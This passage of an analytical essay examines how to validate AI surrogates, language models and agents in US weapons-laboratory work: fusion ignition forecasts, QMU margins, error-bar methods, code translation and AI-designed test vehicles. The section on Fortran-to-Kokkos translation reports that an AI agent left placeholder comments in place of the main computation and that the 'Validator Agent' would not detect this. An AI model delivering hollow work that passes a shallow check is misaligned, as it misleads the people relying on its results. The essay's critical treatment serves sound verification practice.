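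The figure now usually quoted is higher. In *Science* in 2025, Brian Spears and colleagues at Livermore described a version built on 150,000 simulations, which gives the December shot a 74% probability of ignition and the previous design about 0.5%. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reported the 74% as the probability the model had assigned to the experiment. But Kelli Humbird, one of the paper's co-authors, told Gizmodo that later changes to the model's physics had raised the figure from 50 to 70%. Gizmodo calls this a gain in accuracy, though she was probably describing the probability of ignition, since a single shot has no accuracy rate.

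On that reading, the 50% is a forecast and the 74% is a hindcast, calculated after the team knew the shot had ignited. The changes may well have improved the physics. But a team that knows the answer is more likely to keep changes that move the model towards it, even when acting in good faith. A reviewer judging how well the method predicts should use the number that the laboratory's leaders saw before the shot.

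The predicted chance of ignition for the older design has changed even more, from 17.3% or 7% to 0.5%. None of its four listed shots ignited. That would happen 47% of the time if the true chance per shot were 17.3%, 75% of the time at 7% and 98% of the time at 0.5%. The four failures fit the lowest figure best but can't rule out the others, so the headline contrast between the two designs depends heavily on the version of the model.

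### What one correct forecast shows

Engineers call a model calibrated when they have tuned it, but forecasters use the word differently. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, which only a run of forecasts can show. One ignition is only about one and a half times as likely under a forecast of 74% as under a forecast of 50%. A single shot could hardly have shown the 50% forecast to be wrong, since success and failure would have fitted it equally well.

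The forecast of the yield was a harder test. The team projected two to three times the 2021 record, roughly 2.7 to 4.1 megajoules, and the result fell inside that range. Spears recalled that it lay towards the upper end of the model's 50% probability region. Before the shot, no experiment at the facility had released more energy than the laser delivered, so this is good evidence that the method had captured something real about the new design. Humbird cautioned at the time that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model".

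Kustowski and colleagues wrote in November 2023 that later shots with the 2.05-megajoule laser had confirmed the predictions. A fair score would be the share of those shots that landed inside the model's 50% region, which should be about half. If nearly all did, the model's uncertainty estimate would be too large. Telling a true 74% chance of ignition from a true 50% chance by counting ignitions would take about 30 shots of one design. Kustowski and colleagues put the rate at about ten full-scale fuel shots a year, and Humbird puts it at a couple of dozen ignition attempts, so 30 shots would take one to three years.

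Livermore has suggested that ignition supports using these methods elsewhere, including in stockpile stewardship. The methods carry over in principle, but the team learned the pattern of flaws from repeated shots of a similar design and found out within a day whether the forecast was right. For a warhead's nuclear performance, there are no new repeated tests to learn from and no result to check the forecast against.

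### What stands in for a full-scale test

The laboratories have to combine evidence from partial sources. For example, if engineers were never again allowed to load an instrument bracket to failure, they would still have records of old brackets that broke. They could also pull apart samples of the steel and the welds, and load a complete bracket to well below its limit to measure how it bends.

Only the old records include all the effects together, so only they could reveal an effect the model leaves out. But those brackets had different shapes, and the people who tested them chose what to measure for their own purposes. Tests of parts are new, closely controlled and cheap enough to repeat. They can show that the model predicts a weld's strength correctly, but not how the weld behaves when the plate beside it is also bending. The low-load test includes that interaction but doesn't reach the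 conditions that matter most.

Archived nuclear tests correspond to the old brackets, and experiments on materials and components correspond to the weld samples. Subcritical experiments are like the low-load test, but with real plutonium instead of steel. The National Ignition Facility can also reach extreme conditions on a tiny scale, which the bracket engineers cannot do. FedScoop reported that the December shot reached 150 million degrees and twice the pressure inside the Sun. Such a shot can test how a code treats hot, dense matter, but not how a weapon behaves, because a weapon differs in size, shape and materials.

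The 1,054 US nuclear tests covered many designs and purposes, so they are not repeated draws from the conditions of a present-day question and should not be counted as 1,054 trials in the zero-failure formula. For each archived test, an assessor would do better to ask which part of the model it exercises, how close it is to the present use, and whether anyone used it to tune the code. The answers for the laboratories' own codes are not public.

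### Judging a model by the records that shaped it

Even a model's developers can find it hard to tell whether they used a record for tuning. Anderson and colleagues warn that teams with little data tend to test repeatedly on the same records, which leaks information from the test into the model. This can happen even if nobody trains on the records. Suppose each version of a model would fail 20% of the time in real use, and the team has ten test records. Each version has an 11% chance of passing all ten. If the team tries 20 versions and their errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one will get a perfect score. Real versions resemble one another, so the chance is lower in practice, but the best version's score still overstates its reliability.

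The ignition team's slides contain a mild example. They show that the variability model reproduces the results of the older design's shots, which the team used to build it. That agreement confirms that the fit worked, while the December forecast tested whether the model also worked for something new.

Several precautions reduce the problem:

- **Seal some records before work starts.** A person outside the team holds them and opens them once, after the team has fixed the model. With four sealed records a clean result leaves a failure rate of up to 53% open, so the seal mainly protects against gross faults.
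- **Refit without each record in turn.** The team removes one whole test, tunes the model on the rest and predicts the missing one. This uses scarce data well, but the designers chose the form of the model with every record in mind, and refitting does not undo that.
- **Write the forecast down before the experiment.** It should include the range as well as the best guess, as Livermore's did. A laboratory can do this for every component test and subcritical experiment, and over some years build up the run of forecasts that a single shot could not provide.
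- **Log every comparison.** A reviewer who knows that the team tried 20 versions will discount the winner's score.
- **Choose new experiments that separate rival versions.** The 50 cm bar is worth more than a second reading at 30 cm, because the two explanations agree at 30 cm.

When tests are few, relying on explanations of a model's reasoning instead requires care, because a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong prediction. Anderson and colleagues describe a network at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that sorted signals plotted as images. Experts expected it to attend to vertical stripes, and maps of its attention sometimes showed that it did. But some of those maps belonged to predictions of "curtains", a category left over from the everyday photographs on which the network had first been trained.

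Language models make it easier to use up the archived data available for checking predictions. If the designers' assistant that the 2023 strategy proposed is trained on old test results, the laboratory can no longer use those results to check its predictions, because the assistant may be recalling a correct answer rather than predicting it. The laboratory would have to set some results aside before training begins. A sealed record also stops being a valid check once a team has opened it and changed the model in response. It becomes calibration data, and under the moratorium there will be no new full-scale test to replace it.

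## Turning uncertainty into a decision

A manager deciding whether to accept a part needs to know whether a prediction could be wrong by enough that the part actually exceeds its limit. To judge this, the weapons laboratories use Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU), which compares a safety margin with its uncertainty.

### The margin and the ratio

QMU suits quantities with a cliff, a point beyond which performance collapses. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) explained it in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, written for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. Their example was the spark in a petrol engine. The fuel doesn't ignite unless the spark's energy reaches a threshold, and making the spark stronger beyond that point makes almost no difference.

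Congress later requested a second review, the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009). In its simplest example, an electrical device needs 100 volts to work, and in tests of many such devices this requirement varies by no more than 5 volts. Engineers build a supply that delivers 150 volts, give or take 10.

M = best estimate − threshold = 150 − 100 = 50

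U = 10 + 5 = 15

M / U = 3.3

If 10 and 5 volts are the largest possible errors, the weakest supply delivers 140 volts and the most demanding device needs 105, so every pairing works. Any ratio above 1 would give the same assurance.

Livermore and Los Alamos began developing the method in 2001, and their weapons directors described it in a white paper two years later. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the procedure in *Nuclear Weapons* (2006). Experts draw up a watch list of the factors most critical to a weapon's operation, then estimate a margin and an uncertainty for each. If the ratio of margin to uncertainty is low, the laboratory can widen the margin or reduce the uncertainty. Eardley and colleagues heard that most of the ratios lay between 2 and 10. One component had an unsatisfactory ratio, so its designers changed the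 design to raise it, which slightly lowered another component's ratio.

The two laboratories do not combine the list into one score. NNSA's science advisers had seen no evidence of a method, even in principle, for using these ratios to calculate the probability that the whole nuclear package would work.

### What a ratio of 2.5 means

According to GAO, the white paper required the margin to exceed the uncertainty "significantly" but did not define the word. Eardley and colleagues thought that how much larger the margin must be depends partly on the consequences of failure, since a helicopter engine has to be far more reliable than a car engine. It also depends on what U, the uncertainty, represents.

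Laboratories can mean different things by U. For the 2007 assessment of the stockpile, Sandia and Livermore used one standard deviation and Los Alamos used two, according to the National Research Council's *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*. If the errors follow a bell curve, a part with a ratio of 2.5 has about a 1 in 160 chance of falling below the threshold when U is one standard deviation, and about a 1 in 3.5 million chance when U is two.

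The bell curve is also an assumption. If the errors followed a Lorentzian curve, whose tails fall away slowly, and U were its half-width, the chance of failure at a margin of 2.5U would be 12%.

Even M has two definitions. Eardley and colleagues subtracted U when calculating the margin, so their ratio of M to U is always 1 lower than the National Research Council's. They calculated that a ratio above 2 gives better than 99.8% assurance when U is one standard deviation of a bell curve. A part that scores 2 by their definition would score 3 by the more common one, so an engineer who applied their threshold of 2 to the more common ratio would accept parts with a failure rate of up to 2.3%.

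GAO also found that Livermore and Los Alamos combined separate uncertainties in different ways, and Livermore officials conceded that their method had limited scientific support. Los Alamos preferred not to calculate a single ratio, partly because customers such as the Defense Department might think the method more formal than it was. Three years later, the National Research Council had still not seen any laboratory try to compare the competing methods. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the laboratories have since settled on one.

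A less obvious fault, and one that matters more for AI tools, is that a team reports a better ratio if it looks for fewer causes of error. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology* points out that U depends on which inputs the analysts choose to vary, and that varying more of them will almost certainly widen it. If nobody measures a surrogate's error, the surrogate adds nothing to U, and the part looks as safe as it did with the full code.

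The committee nevertheless called QMU "a sound and valuable framework", provided that experts continue to judge the results. Eardley and colleagues proposed measuring the quality of that judgement by counting the nuclear tests that had confounded their planners. From informal conversations, they guessed about 24 out of nearly 1,200, or 2%. They suggested that a historian from outside the weapons program do the count properly. The same measure would suit a surrogate if the team logged every time a later full run or test fell outside the stated uncertainty.

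### Variation between parts and gaps in knowledge

An analysis might give a steel hanger that holds up a heavy machine a 90% chance of being strong enough. The National Research Council showed with a similar example that this figure can describe two very different situations.

A hanger can have a 10% chance of being weak for two reasons. In one case, engineers know the steel well but the factory's tolerances are loose, so one hanger in ten is weak. Adding a second hanger that can carry the whole load alone cuts the chance of a fall to 1%. In the other case, the hangers are practically identical but nobody is sure how strong the steel is. There is a 10% chance that all of them are weak, so a second hanger doesn't help. To distinguish these cases, the committee recommended an idea from risk analysis called probability of frequency. The engineer reports what share of hangers will hold and, separately,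 how sure she is of that share.

From level 2 upwards, Sandia's scale already calls for analysts to separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty, though *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains* (2025) cautions that engineers cannot always tell them apart. A surrogate's error is fairly clearly epistemic. Analysts use the same model to assess every hanger, so if it overstates the strength of thin ones, the error affects every thin hanger in the batch. Fitting a second hanger based on the surrogate's predictions would therefore give much less protection than a calculation that assumes independent failures suggests.

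### The errors a learned model adds

Four sources of error come with a learned model, in addition to those of the code or data behind it:

- **Sampling.** Retraining on different samples shows how much the prediction depends on the particular runs.
- **Optimisation.** Retraining from different random starts reveals part of this error. A polynomial fit has essentially none, as Jakeman and colleagues note, which is a good reason to try one first.
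- **Architecture.** A wider network, or a different kind of model, would give different answers from the same data. The team has to build some of these rivals to find out.
- **Extrapolation.** Retraining cannot measure this error, so the team needs full runs or physical tests under the new conditions.

Jakeman and colleagues warn that quantifying only one kind of error, as many methods do, is typically not enough. Suppose that for the hanger, retraining on new samples moves the predicted strength by 3 kilonewtons, new random starts move it by 2, and other model designs move it by 3.5. The team varied these one at a time and has no reason to expect them to move together, so it combines them in quadrature, the square-root rule from the shelf bracket. The result is about 5 kilonewtons, whereas a team that tried only new random starts would have reported 2.

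### A worked example: the hanger

The numbers here are illustrative. The hanger must carry 120 kilonewtons, about the weight of 12 tonnes, and the engineers' best estimate of its strength is 150 kilonewtons, so the margin M is 30. Their uncertainty U is 12, made up of 7 for the hanger's strength and 5 for the load. The ratio M/U is 2.5, above the minimum of 2 that the company set in advance.

Now the team replaces the slow strength calculation with the surrogate. The surrogate's error is 5 for hangers within the thickness range where the team has validated it. For thinner hangers, a few full runs suggest an error of 25. The table leaves the margin unchanged to isolate the effect of that error.

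| Strength calculated by | Added error | U and ratio, combined in quadrature | U and ratio, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full code | 0 | 12, ratio 2.5 | 12, ratio 2.5 |
| Surrogate, inside the validated range | 5 | √(12² + 5²) = 13, ratio 2.3 | 12 + 5 = 17, ratio 1.8 |
| Surrogate, outside it | 25 | √(12² + 25²) = 27.7, ratio 1.1 | 12 + 25 = 37, ratio 0.8 |

Inside the validated range, the company accepts the hanger if it combines the errors in quadrature and rejects it if it adds them, even though the steel and the surrogate are the same. Outside the range, it rejects the hanger under either rule, but if it required only a ratio above 1, the two rules would again lead to different decisions.

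Quadrature is the usual rule for independent errors, which partly cancel on average. Adding assumes that they all push the same way. The cases in between follow

U = √(12² + 5² + 2 × r × 12 × 5)

where r is the correlation between the two errors, 0 for quadrature and 1 for a plain sum. The ratio drops to 2 when r is about 0.47. The team could estimate r by load-testing some hangers, and comparing the full code's error on each with the surrogate's. But with ten tests, two entirely unrelated errors will often show a correlation as large as 0.47 by chance. The test data can't settle which rule is right, so the company should choose one before it sees the ratio.

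Engineers made the same choice when they added 7 and 5 to get the uncertainty of 12. Combining them in quadrature would have given 8.6, and the hanger would have started with a ratio of 3.5. A sensible compromise is to use quadrature for errors that vary independently from part to part and to add errors that come from ignorance. The National Research Council similarly held that when engineers have no sound basis for assigning probabilities to an uncertainty, they can only put bounds on it. The surrogate's error of 25 is of this kind, because a few runs give its rough size but not its distribution.

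The ratio also helps in deciding where to spend effort. With summed errors, the hanger would need a margin of 74, and so a strength of 194, to reach a ratio of 2 outside the validated range. Eardley and colleagues warned that a change made to increase a margin may add uncertainty, and a much thicker hanger could well fall outside the old test data. Running the full code once on this hanger removes the surrogate's error and restores the ratio to 2.5.

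A change of tools can be mistaken for ageing. The National Research Council considers the ratio most useful for following one system over the years, and it warned that the method might change faster than the warheads do. Suppose corrosion reduces the hanger's strength by 1 kilonewton a year. If the team kept using the full code, the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 2 in six years. Switching to the surrogate would immediately cut it from 2.5 to 2.3, even with the uncertainties combined in quadrature, which is as large a drop as more than two years of corrosion would cause. The team should calculate the ratio with both tools in the year it switches.

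### How learned models estimate their own error

Many learned models now provide an error bar with each prediction. Putting this error bar straight into U may be reasonable for hangers like those in the training data. But the three common methods of calculating it each depend on an assumption that extrapolation tends to break.

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately, and their disagreement serves as the error bar. The five retrained bracket surrogates predicted between 141 and 153 megapascals, with a standard deviation of 4.6. The method assumes that the models disagree more where they are more wrong. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) uses five networks to predict how fast the hot gas in a fusion machine would drift out of position. For the most extreme conditions in the planned SPARC machine, the 90% intervals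 contained the physics code's answer 81.4% of the time and the 95% intervals 88.7%. The intervals had widened, but they still missed about twice as often as they should have. The study also took the code's answers as the truth, so these figures don't account for any error in the code.

A Gaussian process assumes that the output changes smoothly and that nearby inputs give similar answers. The engineer, or a fitting program, picks the distance ℓ over which answers stay similar and the overall spread s. For one error-free training run and a common choice of formula, the error bar at distance d from that run is

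s √(1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²))

The error bar is zero at the training run and grows to s far away. With s = 25 kilonewtons and ℓ = 4 millimetres, a hanger 2 millimetres thinner than the training case gets an error bar of 12 kilonewtons. If the strength really varies over 2 millimetres instead of 4, the bar should have been 20. The bar also never exceeds 25, but the predicted strength might be wrong by far more if a very thin hanger tears at a bolt hole, which none of the training hangers did.

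Jakeman and colleagues recommend Gaussian processes for predicting a single quantity from few inputs and limited data, conditions common to many engineering problems. The error bars hold only if the assumed smoothness and noise are right, and *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) describes some mistake in these assumptions as nearly certain in practical chemistry models. *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (2026) measured the effect for a closely related Bayesian method that predicts the forces on atoms. Its error bars contained the true force in 72% of cases for one model and 60% for another, both well short of the target. The worst cases included surfaces and damaged crystals.

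Conformal prediction makes fewer assumptions about the model. The team sets aside some cases, records the surrogate's errors on them, and uses a high percentile of those errors as the error bar. With 19 cases and a target of 90%, the error bar is the 18th smallest error. If new cases come from the same mixture as the ones set aside, the surrogate's error will fall within the error bar at least 90% of the time on average, however bad the surrogate is.

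Coverage that holds only on average leaves two problems. First, the error bar depends on which 19 cases the team happens to draw, and about one set in ten would give an error bar that covers fewer than 81% of new hangers. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) addresses this shortage of data in engineering, and notes that the statistics involved often deter practitioners. Second, the average can hide a weak group. If 5% of hangers are thin, the error bars can miss every one of them and still reach 90% by covering 95% of the rest. In *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026), which concerns particle collisions, two existing conformal methods failed to improve the error bars in particular regions of the data, but a new method reduced the surrogates' overconfidence there.

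Conformal prediction has no control over extrapolation, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) states. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives an example close to the hanger, a network that predicts how a material resists stretching. Its error bars remained useful at fairly high strains, but at very large strains, beyond any in the training or calibration data, they became narrower than the real scatter. The error bars on the heart-electrode surrogates, which also came from held-out cases, failed completely outside the training range.

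Error bars can also rank errors correctly and still be too small to contain the true values. If a model gives three hangers error bars of 1, 2 and 3 and the actual errors are 3, 6 and 9, the ranking is perfect but every true value lies outside its bar. *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* uses this distinction to explain why another group judged a similar method more favourably. That group tested whether larger error bars went with larger errors.

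Error bars that rank the hangers correctly are good enough for an alarm, even if their scale is wrong, because the team only needs to find the hangers with the widest bars and send them to the full code. Calculating U requires the correct scale as well. If the surrogate gives an error of 5 for a thin hanger when the real figure is 25, the ratio in quadrature comes out at 2.3 instead of 1.1, and the company accepts a part it should have rejected. Outside the validated range, the error figure used in U should come from full runs or load tests of similar hangers.

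### Where a confidence score is enough

Commercial users seldom calculate a margin. A firm that uses AI to read invoices usually relies on an average error rate, or on a confidence score between 0 and 1 that the software gives each reading. Suppose a wrong reading costs $20 to correct and a clerk can check one for $1. The firm should then accept any reading whose chance of error is below 5% and send the rest to the clerk. Customers and suppliers complain about wrong invoices, so within months the firm can see whether readings scored at 0.95 are right 95% of the time, and adjust the cut-off if they are not.

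This works because each error is cheap, there are thousands of cases, and the correct answers later become known. The average cost is then what matters, and a separate margin for each invoice would add work without changing many decisions. The score fails when a supplier changes its invoice format and the software misreads every invoice with high confidence, which is the same problem as with the second hanger. It also fails for a private firm whose errors are rare and severe. No one can tell from a score of 0.95 for "this hanger is safe" whether the predicted strength is 121 kilonewtons or 190, or how serious a wrong answer would be.

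Long before AI, civil engineers partly accounted for uncertainty with a safety factor, which is the strength divided by the largest expected load. The hanger's is 150/120, or 1.25. When U rises from 6 to 30, the ratio of margin to U falls from 5 to 1, but the safety factor stays at 1.25. Building codes compensate by requiring larger factors where experience shows that materials or loads are less certain, which works well for common structures with long records.

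The closest civilian counterpart to QMU for rare, severe failures is probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear power regulators and operators use. Analysts trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, and estimate how often each would happen and how uncertain that estimate is. Sandia officials told GAO that their version of QMU resembled this approach. The National Research Council found that the weapons laboratories had considerable expertise in probabilistic risk assessment but used it too little in QMU.

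## Checking language models, generated code and AI-made designs

A margin calculation needs a figure for the tool's error, and nobody can supply one for a general language model. The bracket surrogate takes a few dimensions and returns a stress in megapascals, so its builders can measure its error by comparing it with the full code at points across the range of each dimension. But a language model accepts any text. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰ possible strings of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but no sample of test questions can represent everything staff will ask next year.

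The output is also hard to measure. One answer may be a paragraph and the next a program, and there is no unit for how far a wrong paragraph is from a right one. Answers to the same question also vary, because most models pick each word partly at random. A laboratory can make the answer repeatable by freezing the model version and turning off most of the randomness, but the answer may still be wrong, and rewording the question may still change it.

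Narrow tasks are an exception. If staff use a model only to copy the peak load from a standard test form into a spreadsheet, every input is a form and every output is a number. They can check the model's entries for 300 forms by hand. If all are correct, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate for that form, instruction and model version.

For broader work, the practical alternative is to check each product by a method that doesn't depend on the model. A load test on a bracket, for example, gives the same result whether a person or a program designed it. The laboratory can then change models without repeating the approval, because its evidence is about the bracket. But any fault that the check can't detect will get through.

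### Tracing a summary to its sources

Suppose an engineer asks a model to summarize a 40-page report on load tests, and it writes, "All five brackets carried 10 kilonewtons. The largest droop was 2.1 mm." A checker splits this into separate claims and finds the passage behind each one. An ordinary search program can help by listing where each number from the summary appears in the report and flagging any that don't appear. The checker then compares the meaning of each claim with its passage. The 2.1 mm might be the droop predicted before the test, while the gauge actually read 2.6 mm.

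Asking the same model whether its summary is accurate is a much weaker check, because it may misread the same sentence the same way again. Using a model from another company is somewhat better, though models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

Tracing a summary's sentences back to the report catches unsupported claims but misses omissions. Suppose the report also records that one bracket cracked at a weld at 9 kilonewtons and that the inspector thought the crack superficial. Both sentences of the summary would still trace to the report. To catch the omission, the checker has to list the report's exceptions and failed runs before reading the summary, then look for them in it. That takes nearly as long as writing the summary by hand, so it makes sense only when a decision depends on the summary. Otherwise, staff can use the summary as an index and read the passages it points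 to.

### Testing translated code

Many scientific programs are written in Fortran, a 1950s language that many graphics processors in new supercomputers don't support directly. Laboratories therefore want to move these programs to C++ with Kokkos, a library that lets the same code run on processors from different makers. NNSA's simulation program has funded research on using language models for this translation, including *LLM-Assisted Translation of Legacy FORTRAN Codes to C++* (2025).

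At Los Alamos, Gupta, Kamalakkannan and colleagues had a team of AI agents translate, compile, test and speed up six pieces of numerical code, each 129 to 256 lines long, without human help (*From Legacy Fortran to Portable Kokkos*, 2025). They ran four models five times on each piece. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini-high completed the process most reliably and produced code that outperformed the Fortran originals, for a few dollars. Two models with openly available weights worked on the simpler pieces but did poorly on harder ones, such as those in which many processors have to combine their results into one.

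Five runs give only a rough idea of reliability. Even if a model succeeded in all five on one piece of code, its true failure rate there could be as high as 45%.

The instructions that Gupta and colleagues gave the agents show that, during development, the translating agent had left placeholder comments where the main computation belonged. It had also omitted the command that makes the program wait for the processors to finish before it reports a time or a result. The "Validator Agent" checks that the output is valid C++ with no comments or other stray text. It would flag a placeholder comment, but it doesn't check whether the computation or the wait command is there. This is much less than validation means in engineering, so the agent's name could mislead someone reading an approval file.

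Three kinds of test can find such faults without relying on the model, but each misses some of them. In the heated rod example, the temperature should follow sin(πx), and the heater supplies 2π, or about 6.28, units of heat in total. Suppose the translated program divides the rod into 40 pieces and, because of a mistake in rewriting a loop, leaves out the heat supplied at the midpoint.

**A reference solution** reveals the error because the program gives a peak temperature of 0.94 instead of 1. However, the test checks only the features that the reference problem uses. If the real rod joins two metals and the program swaps their conductivities, the program will still pass a test on a rod of one metal.

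**A conservation test** compares the heat going into the rod with the heat coming out at its ends. Here the specification calls for 6.28 units going in, but 6.04 come out. The tester has to take the heat input from the specification, because a program that adds up the heat it actually applied would report 6.04 in and 6.04 out. The test can't detect swapped conductivities, because in a steady state all the heat leaves the rod, whatever it is made of.

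**Comparison with the old code** can use the laboratory's real problems, including their odd shapes and mixed materials. The old code has gained credibility over decades of comparison with experiments, and some of that credibility extends to the new code, but only for problems on which the two agree. The comparison can't reveal faults that both codes share.

The comparison also needs a tolerance. Fortran stores a plain "0.1" to about seven digits, while C++ stores it to about sixteen. The two programs can therefore differ in the eighth digit even if neither has a mistake, and in some problems that difference grows until the results look nothing alike.

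*Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, translated a whole climate model, NICAM, under human review. The agent worked through about 140,000 lines of Fortran and produced 35,000 lines of C++. Two runs of a climate model that differ only by rounding soon give different weather, so the team compared the statistics of an ensemble of 100 runs, each started slightly differently. The translation was statistically consistent with the original and ran 1.71 times as fast on the same type of processor.

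"Statistically consistent" means that the test detected no difference, so the result's value depends on how small a difference the test could have detected. With 100 runs of each version, a standard test would more often than not miss a shift in the average smaller than a quarter of the run-to-run spread. That may be fine for a climate study, but a weapons laboratory would need to decide how large a shift matters before choosing the number of runs.

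### Agents that propose fusion designs

A proposed design needs an independent simulation and then an experiment. Livermore's published work on fusion capsules shows what agents can do with simulation alone. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MADA, in which several agents divide the design work. A planning agent takes a request in plain English. Others edit the input file for Livermore's physics code MARBL, submit the runs to a supercomputer, and analyse the results to suggest the next designs. The team gave each agent a limited set of tools instead of letting it run any code it wrote, because that made the system more reliable. People can also read the messages the agents send each other.

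For a problem with five adjustable features, such as the thicknesses of the capsule's layers, the system typically runs about 3,000 simulations and trains an emulator, or surrogate, on them. The agent then went through nine rounds of 20 designs, using the emulator's plots after each round to choose the next. The best design of the first round would not have ignited. By the ninth round, all 20 designs were past the combination of temperature and density at which fusion fuel should keep burning by itself.

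All of this happened in simulation. Shachar and colleagues write that experimental use would still require calibration to experimental data, uncertainty quantification, an allowance for the physics the model gets wrong, and validation against measurements.

Any search that relies on a surrogate also favours designs that the surrogate overrates. Suppose 20 brackets all have a true peak stress of 150 megapascals, and the surrogate's errors on them are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3%. The bracket that looks best is no better than the others, but its predicted stress will on average be about 142 megapascals. With 1,000 brackets, the figure falls to about 135.

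Rerunning the final designs on the full code removes this illusion, and for MADA it should take little computing time. In earlier work with the same kind of emulator, one run of the physics code took about five minutes. At that speed, running the last 20 designs one after another would take under two hours. Running all 180 would take 15 hours, compared with 250 hours for the 3,000 training runs, so for a search this short the emulator may have used more computing time than it saved. It is more useful afterwards, because designers can reuse it to study how sensitive a capsule is to small changes.

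Rerunning the same code with the same input file exposes only the emulator's errors. *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design* (Buntz, 2025) reports that one of MADA's agents turns hand-drawn diagrams of a capsule into thousands of simulations. If the agent misread one dimension, every simulation would have the same fault, and comparing them would not reveal it. A person should therefore build at least one input file from the drawing without the agent's help, preferably for a second code written by a different team.

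*Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems* (2026) applies MADA to two fluid instabilities that can stop a capsule from igniting, and presents it as an improvement on workflow systems that need hand-written scripts. Those scripts are tedious to write, but a reviewer can read and rerun them. For a reviewer to check an agent's work in the same way, the agent has to save the exact input files and the order of the runs.

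The record should also include the design goal. Shachar and colleagues note that maximizing total energy can give a design that fails after a slight change, and that designers weigh several goals together. Their system lets the user state a broad aim and leaves the agent to try different measures of success. This helps exploration, but a reviewer needs to know which measure was used to select the final design and whether anyone chose that measure after seeing the results.

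### Aires Tide, from specification to balloon drop

Aires Tide went further than MADA because the laboratories built and flew the result. SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, an interview with Sandia's project leads, lists the licensed frontier model as "OpenAI Version 3", probably the reasoning model o3.

Work began in October 2025. Simulations of heat flow and vibration on El Capitan narrowed down the model's thousands of options. Sandia had also connected the AI to its simulation tools, so the AI could start runs itself. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, gave SIGNAL Media the example of a structure that must hold the payload in place without heating up on the way through the atmosphere. The AI runs some simulations, compares the results and offers the engineer several options. In a talk abstract on Oak Ridge National Laboratory's page *Siva Rajamanickam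 PhD*, Sandia's Siva Rajamanickam describes the project as an example of "closed-loop" workflows, in which models drive simulations and learn from the results.

NNSA's administrator wrote in War on the Rocks that the vehicle's "principal designer was another machine". Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* describes a narrower role for AI. AI tools designed the internal shape and structure, including where to put sensors and power connections, and helped the vehicle cope with heat and stress. People made the final selection and checked it against the original requirements.

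The engineers made a carbon-fibre prototype in January 2026. They printed the final version in Inconel, a heat-resistant nickel alloy, as seven rings nested inside one another. The nested rings were 18 inches high and formed an 11-foot cone once assembled. Printing took less than six days.

Sandia ran wind-tunnel tests, and in May the team dropped two smaller vehicles from a hydrogen balloon at about 32,000 feet over the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Simple flight controls kept them stable, and sensors measured shock and vibration. The team recovered one vehicle. Sandia describes the vehicle it dropped on 19 May as half scale.

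Simulation, then human choice, then experiment is the right sequence for a design that came from a language model. The simulation is probably the weakest step, because the AI could start the runs itself. If it also set the loads or boundary temperatures, one mistake could affect both the design and the test used to approve it. It is not clear from outside who set up the deciding runs.

### Testing the claims of "15 times cheaper" and "seven times faster"

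Because NNSA (2026) gave no baseline for either claim, outsiders can test them only against other published figures. Those figures are close to the claims but don't match them.

| Published figure | Source | What it works out to |
|---|---|---|
| Seven times faster | NNSA | Against a two-year project, about 3.4 months |
| Five months, where about two years is normal | Sandia National Laboratories | 4.8 times faster |
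| 15 times cheaper | NNSA, Sandia National Laboratories | $67,000 to $133,000, if an ordinary vehicle costs $1–2 million |
| "Perhaps a tenfold reduction in cost per flight test" | NNSA's administrator in War on the Rocks | $100,000 to $200,000, if he meant the vehicle alone |

Sandia's five months run from October to March. Counting to the drop on 19 May gives about seven and a half months, roughly three times faster than a two-year schedule. NNSA's factor of seven may refer only to making the vehicle, which would explain the difference, but NNSA did not specify this in its announcement. Both cost figures can be right, since a flight test includes expenses that printing doesn't reduce. Turner told SIGNAL Media that the team has the data for cost and time comparisons, so NNSA could resolve both questions by publishing the data.

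A price per vehicle would also leave out supercomputer time, staff at several sites and the work of loading the model onto Venado. Spreading those costs over many vehicles would be fair, but so far there are only a few.

Sandia credits printing the seven pieces together with a significant cut in time and cost, so AI may not account for all of the saving. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fine-tuning flight testing* describes a suborbital test of a titanium vehicle that the same Kansas City operation in New Mexico had also 3D-printed. To isolate the AI's contribution, engineers could design a vehicle to the same specifications without AI and print it on the same machine. Turner's account suggests that the AI helped by running design variations that engineers would otherwise have set up by hand.

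The two successful drops show that this way of working can produce, within eight months, a vehicle that flies stably and returns data. They are weak evidence of reliability, since by the zero-failure formula the failure rate could still be as high as 78%. They are also only one trial of the design method, so a laboratory that wanted to know how often the method succeeds would have to count projects, including any it abandoned.

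The conditions were mild compared with those the vehicle is meant to measure. Even without air resistance, an object falling from 32,000 feet reaches only about 440 metres a second, while a long-range missile's warhead re-enters the atmosphere at roughly 7,000. Each kilogram of the warhead carries about 250 times as much kinetic energy, much of which becomes heat. Scale also matters, because a half-scale copy of a structure in the same metal vibrates at about twice the frequency.

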